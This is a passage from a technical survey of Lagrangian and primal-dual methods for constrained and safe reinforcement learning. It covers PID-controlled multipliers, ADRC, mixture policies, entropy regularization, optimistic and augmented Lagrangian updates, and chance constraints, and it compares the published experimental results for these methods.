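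Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary momentum with step size η is also a special case, with ν = m, κᵢ = η/(1 − m) and

κₚ = −ηm/(1 − m)².

When m is positive, the proportional gain and the friction are both negative, so the multiplier rises faster when the excess is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing. In the fast/slow example with small steps, any positive momentum makes the oscillation grow. With m = 0.9 and η = 0.001, κᵢ is again 0.01, and each cycle would be about six times as large as the last until p reached 0 or 1. A negative m gives positive friction, which agrees with work by Gidel and others on the benefits of negative momentum in games.

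The experiments come from supervised learning, where constraints can be measured exactly. The first trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, with one constraint per point. Each method was tuned to bring the multipliers as close as possible to their known optimal values after 5,000 steps. Plain gradient ascent, positive and negative momentum, and the Adam optimizer all oscillated or failed to converge. Only νPI found the right multipliers and met every constraint, and it needed κₚ of at least 1. Larger values of κₚ widened the range of κᵢ that worked.

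In the second experiment, an image classifier could use at most 30% of the channels in each constrained layer. Averages over five runs were:

| Update for the multipliers | Test accuracy | Layers' distance from the limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.1% | 27.8 to 5.2 below |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | 26.3 to 2.3 below |
| Momentum of −0.5 | 83.6% | 26.5 to 7.9 below |
| Gradient ascent with resets to zero | 85.3% | 0 to 1.2 above |
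| νPI with κₚ = 8 | 86.2% | 1.7 below to 0.1 above |

Here overshoot means that the network is smaller than necessary, which reduces accuracy. With a single limit on the whole network, overshoot shrank steadily as κₚ increased and eventually turned into a slight violation of the limit, so a designer can find a good κₚ by bisection.

Noise in the measured constraints limits the approach. In a third experiment, on fairness constraints, νPI was unstable without averaging because the proportional term amplified this noise. With ν = 0.99 it was stable and reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. Both ended with the same worst violation, about 1.7%. Reinforcement learning costs are usually noisier, which is why Stooke and colleagues needed such heavy smoothing.

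### Later tests in reinforcement learning

Other groups have since used PID multipliers as a baseline, with mixed results.

| Comparison | Tasks | What it measured | PID compared with the plain update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | 4 in Safety Gym | Violations over all of training, final return | Fewer violations on all 4 for K_I below 0.1 |
| Sootla and colleagues | Pendulums, a robot arm, Safety Gym | Training and final policies | Steadier training, similar final policies |
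| Spoor and colleagues | 8 in Safety-Gymnasium, 2 limits each | Last 5% of training | Average cost over the limit in 7 of 16 cases, compared with 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 with simulated cars, using PPO | All training episodes | Fewer episodes over the limit on 5, more on 2, a tie on 1 |
| *Structural Dual Adaptation* | 18 in HASARD | End of training | Higher reward in all 18, lower cost in 16 |

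In *Sauté RL*, which develops a method for keeping every episode within budget, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found that PID control made training more stable, but the final policies performed much like those of the plain Lagrangian method. They attribute the similar performance to the constraint, since both methods limit only the average cost. Damping the multiplier brings the average cost to its limit sooner, but does not itself narrow the spread of costs between episodes.

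The results of Spoor and colleagues are the least favorable to PID, but they tested only one, very weak setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. Their plain update had a learning rate of 0.035, which is 350 times their K_I. The effect is clearest in a task where a robot had to drive to goals with a cost limit of 10. Plain updates ended with an average cost of 9.1 and PID with 27.5. When the cost is 17.5 over the limit, the proportional term adds only 0.002 to λ. If λ changes once per epoch of 20,000 steps, the integral term adds about 3 over the whole run of 35 million steps, while the standard formula with a rate of 0.035 would add as much in five updates. They in effect compared a fast integral controller with a slow one, with almost no proportional control in either. They acknowledge that other gains might behave differently.

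Their results at different cost limits are more informative. In the four navigation tasks with a limit of 10, PID was never the best of the methods that stayed within the limit. With the same gains and a limit of 25, it was the best in three of the tasks, and no method stayed within the limit in the fourth. This is probably because a looser limit needs a smaller multiplier, which a slow controller can reach sooner.

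Spoor and colleagues used fixed multipliers to trace how return varies with permitted cost. When the robot circled inside a boundary, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then leveled off. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, the curve was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. The slope of such a curve is the shadow price, so the best multiplier and the best gains can differ greatly between two cost limits on the same task. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits, for example 15 and 40 for driving to goals.

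*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports the comparison most favorable to PID. It uses HASARD, a suite of six tasks at three difficulty levels in which the agent sees only first-person video. PID earned more reward than the plain update in all 18 settings, sometimes by a wide margin. In the easiest version of Precipice Plunge, it earned 231.5 compared with 147.2, at almost the same cost. PID's average cost was within budget in 9 settings and never more than 5% over, while the plain update was within budget in only 3.

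### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, object that a PID multiplier's performance depends heavily on its gains, and that good gains for one task rarely suit another. They borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything the controller can't predict, such as noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance, estimates it from recent costs and cancels it.

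The resulting formula still has a proportional, an integral and a derivative term, but unlike in PID, its target and gains change during training. The target starts at the current cost and approaches the limit without oscillating, at a rate c. With a limit of 25, a starting cost of 65 and c = 0.1, the target is about 54 after 10 units of time and 27 after 50. The gradual change avoids a sudden large penalty early on. If the cost starts below the limit, the target does too, so the multiplier can act before any violation. The gains change because they depend on an observer gain, which the algorithm recalculates from how abruptly the cost has been changing. With a constant target and a constant observer gain, the rule is exactly PID.

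The researchers report reductions of up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. With PPO and a limit of 25, ADRC had the lowest share of training episodes over the limit in all eight car tasks:

| Task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car, circle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Racecar, goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racecar, pushing a box | 58% | 71% | 47% |

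Across the eight tasks, the reduction relative to PID ranged from 17% to 60%. Runs with different random seeds typically varied by 10 to 30 percentage points, more than most of the differences between PID and the plain update. In one test on the racecar, removing either the moving target or the changing gains raised the rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%, still below PID's 79%.

Part of ADRC's improvement comes from caution. A policy whose average cost equals the limit will exceed it in many episodes because costs vary around their average. On a hopping task with another algorithm, TRPO, ADRC cut the share of violating episodes from 39% to 1%, but its average cost was 12.0, less than half the limit, and its reward was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. A PID controller with a stricter limit might have achieved similar results. Caution does not fully explain the improvement, however, because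 ADRC had both fewer violations and a higher reward on a swimming task.

The method still needs tuning. When Zhang and colleagues varied one of its control gains on a box-pushing task with PPO, the violation rate was 43% at 0.01, 16% at 0.1 and 86% at 1, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the plain update. Their PID baseline used the same gains (0.1, 0.01 and 0.01) on every task, so the comparison does not show how well PID would do with tuning. The results for other algorithms also call for caution, because two tables report the same pair of violation rates for DDPG, 65.5% and 52.4%, under different tasks and with the labels for PID and the plain method swapped.

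### A multiplier without memory

*Structural Dual Adaptation* drops the running sum altogether. After each batch, it holds the policy fixed and solves a small problem in one variable. The solution balances two estimates of cost: the plain average c, and a weighted average m that gives more weight to trajectories with a high penalized return R − λC. When the solution lies strictly between zero and a preset maximum, it satisfies

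λ = b(c + m − d),

where b sets the strength of the response. Since m itself depends on λ, the algorithm finds the solution by a simple search.

If all trajectories cost about the same, m is close to c, and λ becomes positive once the average cost passes half the budget. The rule then resembles a proportional controller that triggers early, and it does not generally settle at the budget. With b = 0.1 and d = 25, it holds the cost at 17.5 if the task needs a multiplier of 1, and at 25 only if the task needs a multiplier of exactly 2.5. A task that needs a larger multiplier would end up over budget.

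On HASARD, the method stayed within budget in all 18 settings and had the highest reward of any method that did. In two speed-limit tasks, 7% and 13% of its training updates were over the limit, compared with 39% and 42% for the plain update. The paper gives no PID results for these tasks. Surprisingly, the multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as in the plain method. So the multiplier doesn't have to be smooth for training to be safe, provided that it follows the cost closely.

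Testing a version with a fixed trigger at half the budget separates the effect of the early trigger from that of the weighting. On one speed-limit task, this version was over the limit in 25% of updates, compared with 53% for a version triggered at the full budget and 7% for the complete method. Triggering early accounts for much of the improvement, at least on that task.

The largest gains on HASARD probably have another source. In the easiest version of Armament Burden, the new method earned a reward of 19.5, PID earned 9.0, and PPO with no constraint earned 9.7. A cost limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so unconstrained PPO must have fallen far short of it. The penalty may have helped the agent explore, or the implementations may have differed, since the baseline results came from archived runs.

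### Tuning, tasks or cost limits

Tuning explains the sharpest conflict in this evidence. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, while Spoor and colleagues used 0.0001. The studies measure costs and rewards in different units, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but a gain that moves λ by thousandths provides almost no damping when the best λ is around 1.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from when performance was measured. Damping mainly affects training before the policy settles, so its effect should appear in violations counted over all of training, as Stooke and colleagues found, and may disappear when only final policies are compared, as Sootla and colleagues found. HASARD is an exception, with large differences in final reward. A steadier multiplier may have allowed more learning during training, as Stooke and colleagues proposed. Tasks and cost limits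 also matter, mostly because they change the multiplier that the controller has to find. An informative experiment would tune each method equally at several cost limits and report both training and final performance, but none of these comparisons does all of this.

### Limits that no gain removes

Even a perfectly damped multiplier leaves the policy over budget for a while. When the cost has settled at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term has to equal λ*. The standard update's minimum total excess, λ*/K_I for a sum that starts at zero, therefore still applies. In the fast/slow example with λ = 0 and p = 1 at the start, critical damping shortens the initial period of always choosing fast from 167 time units to 147. The rest of the excess builds up while p falls to 0.4. The total is still 100, but with damping the violations then stop.

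More proportional control makes a larger K_I usable, which lowers the minimum. But Sohrabi and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods generally do not keep every intermediate policy feasible, so they judge νPI by whether it meets the constraints by the end of training. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, which reduces violations but does not rule them out.

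Damping also has no effect on the duality gap, which depends on the problem and the policy class. If the agent in the fast/slow example may use only deterministic policies, a PID controller has no equilibrium to reach, so it would keep switching the agent between fast and slow. A proportional term would also make λ jump at every switch.

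## Getting one good policy out of training

Damping can make the multiplier converge to its optimal value λ*, but λ* alone does not identify an optimal policy. Solving the ordinary MDP obtained by fixing λ at λ* may produce a policy that exceeds the budget or earns too little, because, as shown earlier, such policies may also maximize the Lagrangian at λ*. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, call relying on this method the scalarization fallacy.

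An extreme case is the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, described earlier. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. When both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half of its time in the two regions combined, but the constraints require two thirds. When one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, one region gets no time. At multipliers of (1, 1), the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is, so all policies tie.

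Solving the dual problem perfectly would give a designer the best multipliers and the best achievable reward, but it wouldn't rule out any policy. When both multipliers equal x, the dual function is 1/2 − x/6 for x below 1 and x/3 for x above 1. Its minimum, at x = 1, is 1/3, which is also the most time that the agent can spend at the base.

### Averaging over training

The policies that appear during training may be individually bad but good on average. One remedy is to keep them all and use the mixture policy, which draws one at random at the start of each episode. To see why this works, suppose that training starts at λ₁ = 0 and that πₖ is the best policy for the multiplier λₖ in round k. Let eₖ = J_C(πₖ) − d be its excess cost, and let B be the largest possible value of |eₖ|.

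1. Since πₖ maximizes the Lagrangian at λₖ, J(πₖ) − λₖeₖ = g(λₖ) ≥ J*. So J(πₖ) is at least J* + λₖeₖ.
2. The update λ ← max(0, λ + ηeₖ) raises λ² by at most 2ηλₖeₖ + η²eₖ². Since λ² starts at zero and can't become negative, the average of λₖeₖ over training is at least −ηB²/2.
3. The average reward is therefore at least J* − ηB²/2.
4. Each update raises λ by at least ηeₖ, so after K rounds the average excess is at most λ/(ηK), where λ is the latest multiplier. Slater's condition keeps λ bounded, so this limit shrinks to zero.

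In the fast/slow example with η = 0.1, B is 0.6, so the mixture loses at most 0.018 of reward. But it loses nothing in the long run, because two of every five policies in the cycle choose fast. For algorithms that take gradient steps instead of finding the best policy each time, the usual guarantee is that after enough rounds the mixture's reward is within ε of J* and its cost is at most ε over the budget.

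Using the mixture requires storing every policy. The guarantee for natural policy gradients described earlier is trivial at γ = 0.99 until training has run for 490,000 rounds, and keeping a 0.4-megabyte network from each round would take about 200 gigabytes. Averaging the parameters instead would save space but give the wrong policy. Suppose the agent chooses fast with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and that θ is 5 in two rounds out of five and −5 in the other three. The mixture chooses fast 40% of the time, but a policy with the average θ of −1 chooses it only 27% of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider finding a compact description of the average policy a difficult problem in itself.

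A designer who has measured the reward and cost of each stored policy can keep fewer of them. The best probabilities for drawing among the policies solve a small linear program. With m budgets, some optimal solution draws from at most m + 1 policies, by the counting argument used earlier.

A smaller collection of policies still meets the budget only on average over the draw. In one optimal mixture for the monitoring problem, the agent has a 2/3 chance of drawing a policy that alternates between the base and a randomly chosen region, a 1/6 chance of drawing one that stays in region 1, and a 1/6 chance of drawing one that stays in region 2. On average, the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each region. But each of these policies breaks at least one requirement, and in a third of deployments the agent ignores one region completely. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures in safety-critical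 applications because any single policy in them may violate the constraints significantly.

For finite problems, Bai and colleagues avoid the random draw by averaging the occupancy measures from training and reading one ordinary policy back from the result. This takes a single table with one entry per state-action pair. They also train with a slightly tighter constraint so that the final policy does not violate the real one. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best reward, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the earlier method with zero violation. The samples must come from a simulator that the algorithm can query at any state and action.

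### Letting the policy see the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the oscillation and put it to use. They treat λ as part of the state, so the policy π(a | s, λ) can behave differently at different prices. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and teaches the policy to maximize the Lagrangian at each of them, which any reinforcement learning method can do. The multiplier updates take place during deployment:

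1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Follow π(a | s, λ) for T₀ steps.
3. Raise or lower λ by η times the average excess over those steps, without going below zero.
4. Return to step 2, for as long as the agent operates.

The multiplier λ accumulates past constraint violations, and once it is high enough the agent switches to a policy that compensates for them. In the fast/slow example, an agent that carries λ from one episode to the next would choose fast in two of every five episodes.

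In the long run, the trajectory meets every constraint with probability one, and the expected reward per step is within ηB²/2 of the best, by the same argument as for averaging. This guarantee is stronger than the mixture's because it covers each deployment instead of an average over many. It assumes that the trained policy maximizes the Lagrangian at every λ, that Slater's condition holds, and that the average over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. With several constraints, B must bound the length of the whole vector of excesses. In the monitoring problem this gives B² = 5/9, so a step size of 0.5 allows a loss of up to 0.14, which is large compared with the best reward of 0.33.

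The researchers ran the monitoring problem with this step size for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps. In region 1, the agent's probability of staying jumped between 0 and 1, so it never used the optimal policy, but it spent a third of its time there on average. They also tried an ordinary primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy by small gradient steps. The multiplier for region 1 rose above 1 around epoch 382,000, but the policy did not switch until around epoch 390,000 because it had to relearn how to respond. The policy that takes λ as an input switched in the same epoch that the multiplier crossed 1. A shorter delay reduces the overshoot in λ and the size of the temporary violations.

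In a larger experiment, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The requirements added up to only half of the agent's time. There was also no separate reward to maximize, so the experiment tests whether the method meets constraints but not whether it finds the best reward.

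The method has its own drawbacks. The agent must be able to measure its costs in deployment, and it must learn a good policy for a whole range of multipliers even though the task may need only a few. The guarantee also allows long lapses. With η = 0.01 and an update at every step, as in the four-region experiment, the agent has to fall 100 steps behind on a region before that region's multiplier rises by 1.

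### Making the best policy unique

A designer who wants one fixed policy can instead change the objective so that ties disappear. The usual way is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random. For the fast/slow choice, the Lagrangian becomes

L_τ = p − λ(p − 0.4) + τH(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy H is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p = 1/2. The weight τ sets the size of the bonus. Because H is strictly concave, each λ now has exactly one best policy,

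p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

To make p equal to 0.4, the multiplier must be 1 + τ ln 1.5, which is about 1.04 for τ = 0.1.

| λ | Best p with τ = 0.1 | Best p with τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.004 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The policy now changes gradually from fast to slow as λ rises, and the corner in the dual function becomes a smooth curve. When the policy follows gradient steps, the bonus also provides the curvature that the example lacked. Near the solution it adds a friction of τ/0.24 to the spring equation, or about 0.42 for τ = 0.1. This exceeds the critical value of 0.2 at α = 0.01, so the oscillation disappears. In the monitoring problem, the most random policy tosses a fair coin at every step and is also optimal, so at multipliers of (1, 1) any positive τ selects it from the tied policies.

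In both examples, the bonus happens to leave the optimum unchanged, but in general it pulls the policy toward randomness. The total bonus is at most τ ln A/(1 − γ) for A actions, so the agent can lose at most that much reward. With τ = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1.4, where the largest possible return is 100. A smaller τ reduces the loss but makes the policy more sensitive to λ. Near the solution, an error of 0.01 in λ moves p by about 0.02 when τ is 0.1 and by about 0.24 when τ is 0.01. A small τ therefore requires small steps for the multiplier, which slows training.

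Many methods also regularize the multiplier by adding (μ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian. The update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_C − d)),

so λ leaks away slowly unless new violations replenish it, and old errors fade instead of accumulating. The leak has a price. The multiplier can come to rest above zero only where the excess equals μλ, which means that the final policy is over budget. With τ = μ = 0.1, the fast/slow agent settles at p = 0.5, and with τ = μ = 0.01 it settles at 0.41. Ding and colleagues prove that training with a suitably tighter budget removes the violation while keeping the reward within ε of the best.

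### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods change the update step rather than the objective. In each round, the algorithm takes a trial step using the previous gradients, computes new gradients at the point it reaches, and uses these for the real step from the original point. If neither step hits a boundary, this is the same as stepping along twice the newest gradient minus the previous one. When the gradient has been shrinking, the update extrapolates this trend, so the policy and the multiplier slow down before they overshoot.

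Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use eigenvalues to show that plain updates spiral outward when the objective is linear in each player's choice. A similar calculation for the fast/slow example, with α = 0.01, shows that each optimistic step multiplies the distance from the solution by 0.995. The optimistic updates therefore spiral inward, and the spiral's width shrinks by about 27% in each cycle.

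The optimistic multiplier update alone is the equal-gains case of PI control discussed earlier. Ding and colleagues apply the same look-ahead to the policy update, and prove that the distance from the set of solutions then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, even though the return is not concave in the policy. The proof requires all optimal policies to have the same state visitation frequencies. With two actions and γ = 0.99, it also requires a step size no larger than about 0.0000001, though their experiments converged with step sizes of 0.05 to 0.2.

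In one of these experiments, four methods shared a step size of 0.1. The natural policy gradient method oscillated and ended up violating the constraint. The optimistic method barely oscillated and reached the highest reward, and a regularized method with τ = 0.08 came close. PID control was also steady, but its reward was far below the best. Because all four methods used the same step size, the experiment doesn't show how PID would do with gains chosen for the task.

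### The augmented Lagrangian

Another way to break ties is to penalize the square of the violation. For one budget and a penalty weight c, the augmented Lagrangian is

J(π) − [max(0, λ + c(J_C(π) − d))² − λ²] / (2c).

When the expression inside the maximum is positive, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (c/2)(J_C − d)². At λ*, the ordinary Lagrangian never exceeds J*. If λ* is positive, a policy therefore reaches J* in the augmented version only if it maximizes the ordinary Lagrangian and has J_C = d, and any such policy solves the constrained problem. Several policies may still tie, but now all of them are optimal. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty does this without shifting the optimum.

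PI control, as described earlier, amounts to taking gradient steps on this function. The classical augmented Lagrangian method instead maximizes it almost completely before each change in λ. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, apply the method to constrained MDPs. After each maximization, they move λ halfway to max(0, λ + c(J_C − d)). In the fast/slow example, the best response is p = 0.4 + (1 − λ)/c whenever this lies between 0 and 1. With c = 5, training goes as follows:

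| Round | λ | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.425 |

The excess halves every round, and the policy never switches between extremes. In this case, moving λ all the way would reach the solution in one update.

The maximization is the difficult step because the penalized problem is not an ordinary MDP. The weight on cost, max(0, λ + c(J_C − d)), depends on the current policy's cost, so methods that rely on a fixed reward function, such as those based on the Bellman equation, don't apply directly. The gradient is still easy to estimate, since it combines the usual value estimates for reward and cost.

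The penalized problem is concave in the occupancy measure, so standard theory applies to the outer loop. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of the optimum. Round t must be accurate to about 1/t², which takes about t² gradient evaluations, so the total over all rounds is on the order of 1/ε⁶ evaluations.

### What the proofs guarantee

The table compares proved guarantees for the last iterate in finite problems with exact gradients. The error ε applies to both reward and constraint, and the rates leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

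| Method | Gradient evaluations | Work when ε is halved | Solves an inner problem each round | Needs coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as much | No | Disputed |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | ln²(1/ε) | Slightly more | No | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as much | Yes | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, inner loop | 1/ε² | 4 times as much | Yes | No |
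| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, single loop | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times as much | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, single loop with a warm start | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times as much | Only before the first round | No |

The optimistic method's rate depends on constants that vary with the problem and, as both papers by Lu and colleagues point out, may be unbounded.

Coverage means that an episode can start in any state. A delivery robot that always leaves from the same depot violates this assumption. Many proofs use it because a policy gradient gives no information about states that the current policy never reaches, so training could get stuck even when a better route exists. Even when the assumption holds, the resulting bound can be very large. In the augmented Lagrangian analysis, the bound on the error of each maximization grows with 1/ρ_min², where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability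 of any state. With a million equally likely starting states, this factor is 10¹². Ding and colleagues present their regularized method as free of the assumption, but the October paper lists that method among those that require it.

In October, Lu and colleagues removed the assumption by bounding how much the policy changes in every state, visited or not. With an entropy bonus and one constraint, changing λ by Δ changes the log-probability of any action under the best policy by at most 2Δ/(τ(1 − γ)). Their natural policy gradient steps also move the policy toward the best one in all states at once. This solves the optimization problem but not the exploration problem, because the steps use accurate values for every state, and a learning agent has trouble estimating them in states it rarely visits.

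The other practical obstacle is the inner problem, an entropy-regularized MDP that the method with the 1/ε² rate solves to high accuracy before every multiplier update. This takes a modest number of steps in a small finite problem, but in deep reinforcement learning each solution would take a whole training run.

The single-loop method takes one policy step per multiplier update. One step is enough because λ changes very little between rounds, so the previous policy is already close to the new target, and near the target each step roughly squares the remaining error. If the first policy starts close enough, later ones stay close, and the rate improves from 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε^3.5. Getting the first policy close takes a number of extra steps proportional to ln(1/ε). With K policy steps per update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for two steps and 2.375 for three. After the last multiplier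 update, the algorithm fixes λ and trains the policy a little longer before returning it.

Lu and colleagues tested the single-loop method on the two-action problem described earlier, on which the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) kept oscillating for 1,000 rounds. They ran the single-loop method with τ = μ = 0.01 for 950 rounds plus 50 final policy steps, and both its loss of reward and its constraint violation approached zero. According to the formula for the leak, it should still have settled about 0.01 over the limit. On two small grid problems, with 21 and 25 states, it also converged faster than five other methods designed for last-iterate convergence. The researchers tuned all the methods, trying only four settings for their own and 75 for the regularized method of Ding and colleagues.

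### From tables to neural networks

The proofs extend to log-linear policies if the features represent good policies almost perfectly, within the strict error limits given earlier. Lu and colleagues leave the theory for general function approximation to future work.

Li and colleagues come closest to covering deep networks. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback with a safety constraint. This method trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer, and usually penalizes it for moving away from a reference model. The penalty makes the best policy unique at each λ, much as an entropy bonus does. If the algorithm can adjust the probability of every answer freely, optimistic updates converge to the exact solution, with the distance to it shrinking by a constant factor each round. For a parameterized policy, the theorem guarantees only that training ends near the solution.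 It assumes that small changes in the parameters have limited effects on the log-probabilities, and that each policy update is nearly exact. Errors can accumulate to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error of a single update, where ρ is the factor by which the distance shrinks per round, so they can reach 200 times that error when ρ = 0.99.

In a two-action test with step sizes of 0.6, plain updates failed to converge despite the penalty, while optimistic updates reached the solution. The researchers then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the plain version on both helpfulness and safety. The researchers deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the plain version unstable, so the result shows that the optimistic version tolerates large steps better, but not necessarily that it beats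 a well-tuned baseline. Only the multiplier used optimistic updates, while the policy used ordinary PPO-style updates, so the experiment is closer to a test of PI control than of the algorithm in the theorem.

Augmented Lagrangians have also been used with deep networks, though without a proof for that case. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses one to stabilize diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise and can represent several separate good choices. The paper attributes the instability of primal-dual training to the Lagrangian's non-convexity. The extra term in the augmented Lagrangian makes it locally convex.

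Lu and colleagues combined their augmented Lagrangian method with PPO on Safety-Gymnasium, where it performed about as well as PPO-Lag, the standard multiplier method. The two methods also performed about equally well on a small grid problem with log-linear policies, although only the augmented method has a convergence guarantee for such policies. The regularized method of Ding and colleagues, which has a comparable guarantee, performed poorly on the same problem.

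## Chance constraints and the policies that can meet them

Every method so far has relied on the fact that reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad trajectory, which also depends on how the risky moments group into trajectories. If P(τ) is the probability that a policy produces the trajectory τ, then

P(bad) = Σ P(τ) · 1[τ is bad],

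where the sum runs over all trajectories and 1[τ is bad] is 1 for a bad trajectory and 0 for any other. This is linear in the distribution over trajectories. But two policies with the same occupancy measure can have different values of P(bad), so whether strong duality holds depends on the policy class.

### Two chances to take a risk

Suppose an agent acts twice, with no discounting. Each time, it takes either a risky action, which earns 1, or a safe one, which earns 0. A trajectory is bad if it contains any risky action, and the probability of a bad trajectory must be at most δ = 0.19. The state includes the current step but not the agent's first action.

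An agent without memory has to randomize separately at each step. If it takes the risk with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second, it takes neither risk with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which must be at least 0.81. It does best when both factors equal √0.81 = 0.9. The agent then takes each risk with probability 0.1 and earns 2 − 2√0.81 = 0.2.

An agent that remembers its first action can take the first risk with probability 0.19 and then repeat the same choice. The second risk doesn't affect the constraint, because the trajectory is already bad. This agent earns 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 in expectation. No policy that meets the constraint can do better, because a trajectory earns at most 2 if it is bad and nothing if it isn't.

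The next table compares three policies that take the risky action 19% of the time at each step. Their occupancy measures are identical.

| Policy | Reward | Chance of a bad trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first action | 0.38 | 19% |
| Tosses a separate coin at each step | 0.38 | 34% |
| Never takes both risks in one trajectory | 0.38 | 38% |

To find the dual function, note that each trajectory contributes 0 to the Lagrangian if it has no risky action, 1 − λ if it has one and 2 − λ if it has two, plus 0.19λ in every case. One risk is never better than two, so

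g(λ) = max(0, 2 − λ) + 0.19λ.

The minimum is 0.38, at λ = 2. An agent needs no memory to always take the risk or to never take it, so g is the same with and without memory. The duality gap is therefore zero with memory and 0.38 − 0.2 = 0.18 without it.

In the fast/slow example, every way of randomizing tied at the best multiplier, including the right one. Without memory, that no longer happens. At λ = 2 the Lagrangian of a memoryless policy is

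0.38 − p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁),

which reaches 0.38 only if the agent always takes the risk or never does. The best memoryless policy scores 0.2, and no other multiplier would make it a maximizer, since g never falls below 0.38.

The loss grows with the number of steps. Over 100 steps with the same δ, an agent with memory can earn 19, but one without it can earn only 0.21.

### Why memory closes the gap

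The proof of strong duality for expected costs used a policy whose occupancy measure was a weighted average of those of two other policies. For a chance constraint, we need to average distributions over trajectories, which a mixture policy does. If it draws π₁ with probability w and π₂ otherwise, its reward and its P(bad) are weighted averages of the values for π₁ and π₂. The best achievable reward is then a concave function of δ, and the rest of the proof holds under Slater's condition.

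The class of all history-dependent policies has no gap because such a policy can imitate any mixture. It chooses each action with the probability that the mixture would, given the history so far. In the two-step example, the best reward is 2δ for this class and 2 − 2√(1 − δ) for memoryless policies. The memoryless reward is convex in δ and is lower than 2δ for every δ strictly between 0 and 1.

The best mixture in the example draws "always risky" with probability 0.19 and "always safe" otherwise. Neither policy needs memory, but the mixture does, because the initial draw determines the action at both steps.

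### Recording the violation in the state

Storing the whole history is rarely practical. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, point out that a limit on an entire trajectory can't easily be split into a limit for each step, so the usual combination of a Lagrangian with dynamic programming fails. They restore it by adding a function to the state, which is hard to compute with. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, showed that for a fixed number of steps, adding a single bit to the state is enough.

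The bit starts at 1 and changes to 0 permanently at the first violation. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 when the bit changes, its expected total cost is exactly P(bad). The chance constraint is therefore an expected-cost constraint with budget δ on a slightly larger set of states, and all the results from the earlier sections apply. In particular, with one budget, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state. In the two-step example, it randomizes only at the first step. At the second step, it takes the risk if the bit is 0 and plays safe if the bit is 1.

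Schmid and colleagues find the policy in three stages:

1. For a fixed λ, work backward from the last step, giving a bonus of λ for finishing with the flag still up. This is an ordinary MDP, so it has a deterministic solution.
2. Search by bisection for the smallest λ at which the solution is safe enough.
3. Mix two deterministic policies so that the probability of a safe trajectory is exactly right.

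*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same flag in a linear program. The paper also covers tasks in which the agent must reach a target without leaving the safe region. These tasks require a third flag value for trajectories that have already reached the target.

If an episode ends at the first violation, no violation has occurred while the agent is still acting, so it needs no separate flag to record this and memory gives no advantage. If the two-step example ended at the first risky action, the reward would equal P(bad), and both kinds of agent would earn 0.19.

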